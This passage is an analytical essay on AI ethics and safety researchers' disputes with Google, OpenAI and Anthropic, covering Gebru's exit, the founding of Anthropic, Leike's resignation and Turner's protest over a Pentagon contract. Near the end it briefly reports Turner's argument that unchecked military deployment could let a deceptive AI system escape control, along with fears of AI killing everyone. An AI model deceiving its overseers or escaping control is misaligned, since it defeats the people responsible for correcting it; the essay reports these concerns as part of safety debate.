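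Neither study can show what effect hiring had in 2018. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, and only 510 of their 6,442 papers, or 8 per cent, date from that year. Their analysis does not compare authors by employer, degree or how they found their jobs, and many of the authors probably never worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Separate hiring could have kept the fields apart, but companies could equally have hired from communities that were already separate. Separate conferences and funders could also have produced the same number without any influence from companies.

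A researcher could get closer to an answer by comparing what recruits published before and after they joined a company, and by comparing this with the work of people from the same doctoral programmes who stayed in universities. Gebru, for example, had published her study of face analysis services, which reported separate results for Black women, seven months before she started at Google.

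## What staff did when they disagreed with their employers

In the usual account of this hiring, ethics staff were loyal to the groups that AI could harm, and safety staff to a movement or to their laboratory's mission. Research papers are poor evidence of loyalty because authors seldom lose anything by publishing them. Disputes with employers are better evidence because they show what people asked for, how long they kept trying inside the company and what they were willing to lose.

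### Timnit Gebru's last paper at Google

By the autumn of 2020, Gebru had been arguing with Google's managers for two years, sometimes about colleagues. In late 2018 she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told their bosses that people at another institution had accused a man in Jeff Dean's AI group of sexual harassment. Bloomberg reports that about a month later, Dean put the man in charge of a major new research project. Dean dismissed him in July 2019 for "leadership issues". Google said it had started to investigate as soon as it received the reports, and that many of the accounts Bloomberg heard were inaccurate.

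Other arguments were about people outside the company. Gebru criticised Google for failing to support many of the world's languages, including some that millions of people speak in East Africa, where she grew up. In the spring of 2020 she wanted to use data from Waymo, Google's sister company, to study whether self-driving cars detected pedestrians of every skin tone equally well. Waymo's staff asked why her team was interested in skin colour and what it would do with the results, and months of meetings followed before the work could begin.

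When managers at Google did not listen, Gebru sometimes published papers to put pressure on them. She told Bloomberg that "sometimes our strategy was to get papers out externally", because outside attention could change things inside the company.

Gebru's last paper at Google, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", surveyed the risks of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to process and produce language. One risk was that a model trained on internet forums would repeat their prejudices. Dean had indirectly encouraged the subject that spring, when he helped her get a promotion and suggested that she help colleagues develop language models in line with the company's AI principles. But the paper also discussed BERT, a Google model that the company relied on for many of its American search results.

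Shortly before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google's research division, told Gebru to withdraw the paper from the conference or remove the names of the five Google co-authors. Gebru refused by email to retract it and set conditions, writing that she would find a suitable last day if Google could not meet them. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not meet the conditions, that it accepted Gebru's resignation, and that the resignation should take effect at once. Gebru learned of this by text from a member of her team while she was driving across the country to visit her mother.

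Google says that Gebru resigned, while she says that Google fired her. They largely agree on what the emails contained but disagree on whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation. Gebru had offered to arrange a departure date, and Google chose one for her. Her description therefore seems closer to what happened, though she had knowingly put her job at risk.

Dean defended the decision in a memo, writing that the paper ignored too much relevant research, such as work on reducing bias in language models, and that its authors had not given Google the usual time to review it. The co-authors replied that they had shown it to others at Google. Engadget reported that a group of Google employees found that reviewers approved nearly half of all papers a day or less before the deadline, which, if accurate, makes lateness alone a weak explanation for the decision.

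Gebru's team supported her immediately. Its members asked to meet any leader who would listen and demanded that Google bring her back in a more senior role. Mitchell drafted an apology for Dean to give. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers sent management a list of demands for new policies and leadership changes. Gebru did not return, and about a year after she left, she founded a nonprofit, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

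### Margaret Mitchell and the rest of the team

Mitchell stayed at Google and used automated software to search emails for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. Google said she had taken "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" out of the company's network (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that she had been sending private accounts copies of her emails with Gebru about their experiences of discrimination.

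Both descriptions may be true, since the same emails could be evidence of discrimination and confidential company records. When Google locked Mitchell out, her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said it was concerned about retaliation for her activism and her support of Gebru.

Mitchell told Bloomberg that the team had been working hard to help Google make good decisions, and that she had "really wanted to stay there for years more". She had expected to face discrimination when she joined, but had decided that the work was worth it.

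The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its ethics teams under Marian Croak, a senior Black engineer, so Kacholia no longer oversaw them. In May 2021 Croak announced a plan to double the number of AI ethics researchers to 200. A year later Google would not give figures on its progress, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*.

Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker stayed for a year under the new arrangement, then left for DAIR in February 2022. They told Bloomberg that the dismissals had weighed on them and that they wanted to work with Gebru again. They also thought Google had become less willing to listen to its employees, and gave its pursuit of Pentagon contracts as an example. Hanna had found the review of research papers arbitrary because the outcome could depend on the reviewer. In her farewell post, she used sociology to explain Google's behaviour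 in terms of the practices that preserve an organisation's racial hierarchy. Baker was a software engineer but left for much the same reasons, so their ties to the team probably influenced their decisions more than their academic disciplines did.

### The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI in the same month that Gebru left Google, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models.

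Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they also needed alignment work because computing power alone would not give a model the right values. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the first belief but did not seem to take the need for safety seriously enough. The group therefore wanted to build larger models under leaders it trusted, rather than simply slow down.

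The distrust had grown over three years. Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people, described it in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese account of his article by 龙, reports that OpenAI's leaders discussed a "Countries Plan" in 2017 to raise money by selling governments rights to its future AGI. Amodei wrote to them that December that the plan could worsen an arms race and destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI denies ever considering selling AGI to any country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes a similar denial, but adds that *The New Yorker* reviewed documents from the time and concluded the plan was real.

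When OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei tried to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. He also began keeping a record of times when he thought Sam Altman, the chief executive, had misled him.

Amodei's supporters were the colleagues who left with him. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), which also draws on Roose's article, describes a private chat group where the seven discussed which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many processors they would need. After talks with OpenAI failed, the two sides discussed how many staff the group could take, how long each side would avoid recruiting from the other, and whether they could criticise each other in public. The departure ended as abruptly as Gebru's, with OpenAI removing all seven from a company video meeting and cutting off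 their email.

Personal conflict contributed too. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer. Hagey found plenty of evidence that the safety concerns were real, but also slights and power struggles, especially between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The motives are hard to separate because someone who distrusts a colleague will also worry more about that colleague controlling a dangerous technology.

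### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, became co-leader of its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had at the time. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept this promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

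Leike resigned in May 2024, just after his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, announced his departure. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved their team.

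Two weeks after resigning, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). It was his third company in the same field. He seems to have been more loyal to a research problem than to any laboratory, and he changed employers when he thought the current one was holding the work back.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind because Google agreed to supply its AI to the American military without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as he explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He had a typical background for a safety researcher. He had interned for several summers at CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, and then worked there as a postdoc. He also describes himself as a member of the LessWrong community.

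In January 2026 federal immigration officers shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and began campaigning for it to stop. In February the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic unless it dropped its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Turner feared that Google would accept the terms Anthropic was refusing.

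Turner thought a hundred ordinary engineers could quit without changing Google's position, but a few people it could hardly replace might change it. So he focused on Jeff Dean, by now Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition to Dean that about 250 employees signed within a day or two. He also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

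In his own time, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body under the chief scientist. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft. He brought it to a lunch with Dean in March, but Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Turner then sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never told him whether they had assessed it.

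News of Google's deal came out in late April. According to Turner, the contract had no binding restriction, only a statement that the military "should not" use the AI for certain purposes. He had already complained publicly while still employed. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

Turner left without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He directed much of his anger at well-known figures in his own field. One was Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Turner writes that Russell agreed at a conference to seek a public statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but that neither the statement nor a promised poll of its members followed. This is only Turner's account, and he does not say what Dean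 told him over lunch. Dean left Google by early August, though no public evidence connects his departure with the contract.

### Whom they stood by

The ethics cases partly fit the usual claim. Gebru tried to protect people for whom products might fail, such as dark-skinned pedestrians and speakers of neglected languages. But her final dispute was also about her right to publish, and Mitchell, Hanna and Baker then acted largely out of loyalty to her. Their loyalty is hard to separate from concern for a wider group, because Gebru belonged to a group the team worried about and the evidence Mitchell collected was about discrimination.

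Amodei and Leike also partly fit the claim, if "the lab's mission" means OpenAI's stated purpose. Both thought OpenAI's leaders were neglecting that purpose, and both chose to pursue it elsewhere over staying loyal to the lab.

The evidence for loyalty to a movement is weaker. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many came from effective altruism. This shows where the company found its staff. In their public explanations, Amodei cited trust, Leike cited priorities and research, and neither mentioned a duty to a movement.

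Turner is the clearest exception to the claim. He had trained and worked in AI safety, but he acted on behalf of people whom the police or the military might kill or put under surveillance, a loyalty usually attributed to ethics staff. Hanna and Baker had also objected to Google's military ambitions in 2022. Turner also connected his objection to the more traditional concerns of his field. He argued that the military would probably run Google's AI on isolated computers without specialists to check its reasoning for signs of deception, which would make it easier for a dangerous system to escape control. But he put this argument in an appendix, and the death of Alex Pretti had prompted his campaign.

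Loyalty to particular colleagues explains several of these moves better than either half of the claim. Hanna and Baker followed Gebru, and Amodei's group left OpenAI together. Turner, by contrast, left largely alone.

### Jobs, money and rank

A person's options also affect what they do in a dispute. Leike could resign and continue nearly the same research at a rival within two weeks. Amodei's group could plan a company because its members thought they could raise the money and hire the researchers. Gebru had no comparable organisation ready when she lost her job, and her institute opened a year later. If she could have taken her whole team to a well-funded competitor in December 2020, Hanna and Baker might not have stayed at Google for another year.

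However, scarce funding only partly explains what the ethics staff did. Mitchell next worked at the AI start-up Hugging Face, so people with her technical skills had alternatives. Turner gave up his salary without another job arranged, even though a competitor was interested in him.

Rank also mattered. As vice-president of research, Amodei could argue directly with OpenAI's leaders and then negotiate the terms of his exit. Gebru and Mitchell led about a dozen people in a division of more than 3,000, and a vice-president could end Gebru's employment with an email. Ethics workers elsewhere told Ali and colleagues that objecting carried similar personal risks.

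Ethics staff and safety staff are hard to compare directly because their companies treated them differently. Google dismissed Mitchell and, by Gebru's account, dismissed her too, so their exits show more about how much disagreement Google would tolerate than about their own loyalties. OpenAI denied Leike's team resources, but he chose to resign. Of the four departures from Google's Ethical AI team described here, only Hanna's and Baker's were clearly voluntary.

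Most staff stayed, including many who objected. After Mitchell's dismissal, some responsible AI researchers at Google told Bloomberg they were fairly optimistic about their prospects there, though they did not want to be quoted. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to refuse classified AI work. Turner wrote in his July essay that he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

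Some employees who disagreed with their company stayed for reasons other than loyalty. Mitchell stayed after Gebru's exit and used the time to gather evidence against Google. Others had families, visas or mortgages to consider, or thought they could do more good from inside. Hassabis likewise argued that having a say in decisions was worth more than a formal oversight board. Turner replied that having a say had not produced a single binding limit in the Pentagon contract. But he acknowledged that an ethics review had led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract, so objections from inside sometimes worked.

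### Departures in 2025 and 2026

More recent disputes have made the contrast between ethics teams and safety teams even less clear. TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software who belonged to neither kind of team, told colleagues that Google's management had "lost its moral compass".

Some DeepMind employees tried to form a union instead of leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 they were considering strikes in which researchers would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. According to the same article, protests and several resignations had led Google to abandon Project Maven in 2018, the drone-footage contract Gebru had opposed before she joined. Current and former employees told Fortune that staff had since lost much of that power.

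Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, was at DeepMind from 2023 until October 2026 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said that she could not work for a company that was going to help kill people. Biddle contrasts her with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. The two kinds of concern remain distinct, but an engineer who worked on power grids could hold the one usually associated with ethics teams.

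Some people left DeepMind that year for reasons other than principle. Fortune (2026) also reported delayed models and uncertainty about whether control was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. He had reportedly told colleagues he was frustrated that the company had become more reluctant to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. Like Gebru's dispute, his disagreement was about publishing, which evidently caused conflict outside ethics teams too.

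Parts of the safety community have also turned against Anthropic, which members of that community helped to build. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. A safety researcher at Anthropic who wanted to be loyal to both the movement and the company would now have to decide which part of the movement to listen to.

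One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and told Axios that he had left two months before he would have received any of his shares (*Scoop*, 2026). But Coxon had helped train Anthropic's models and was not on a safety team (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

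Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, shared Coxon's fear but stayed to work on the problem. He responded publicly that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
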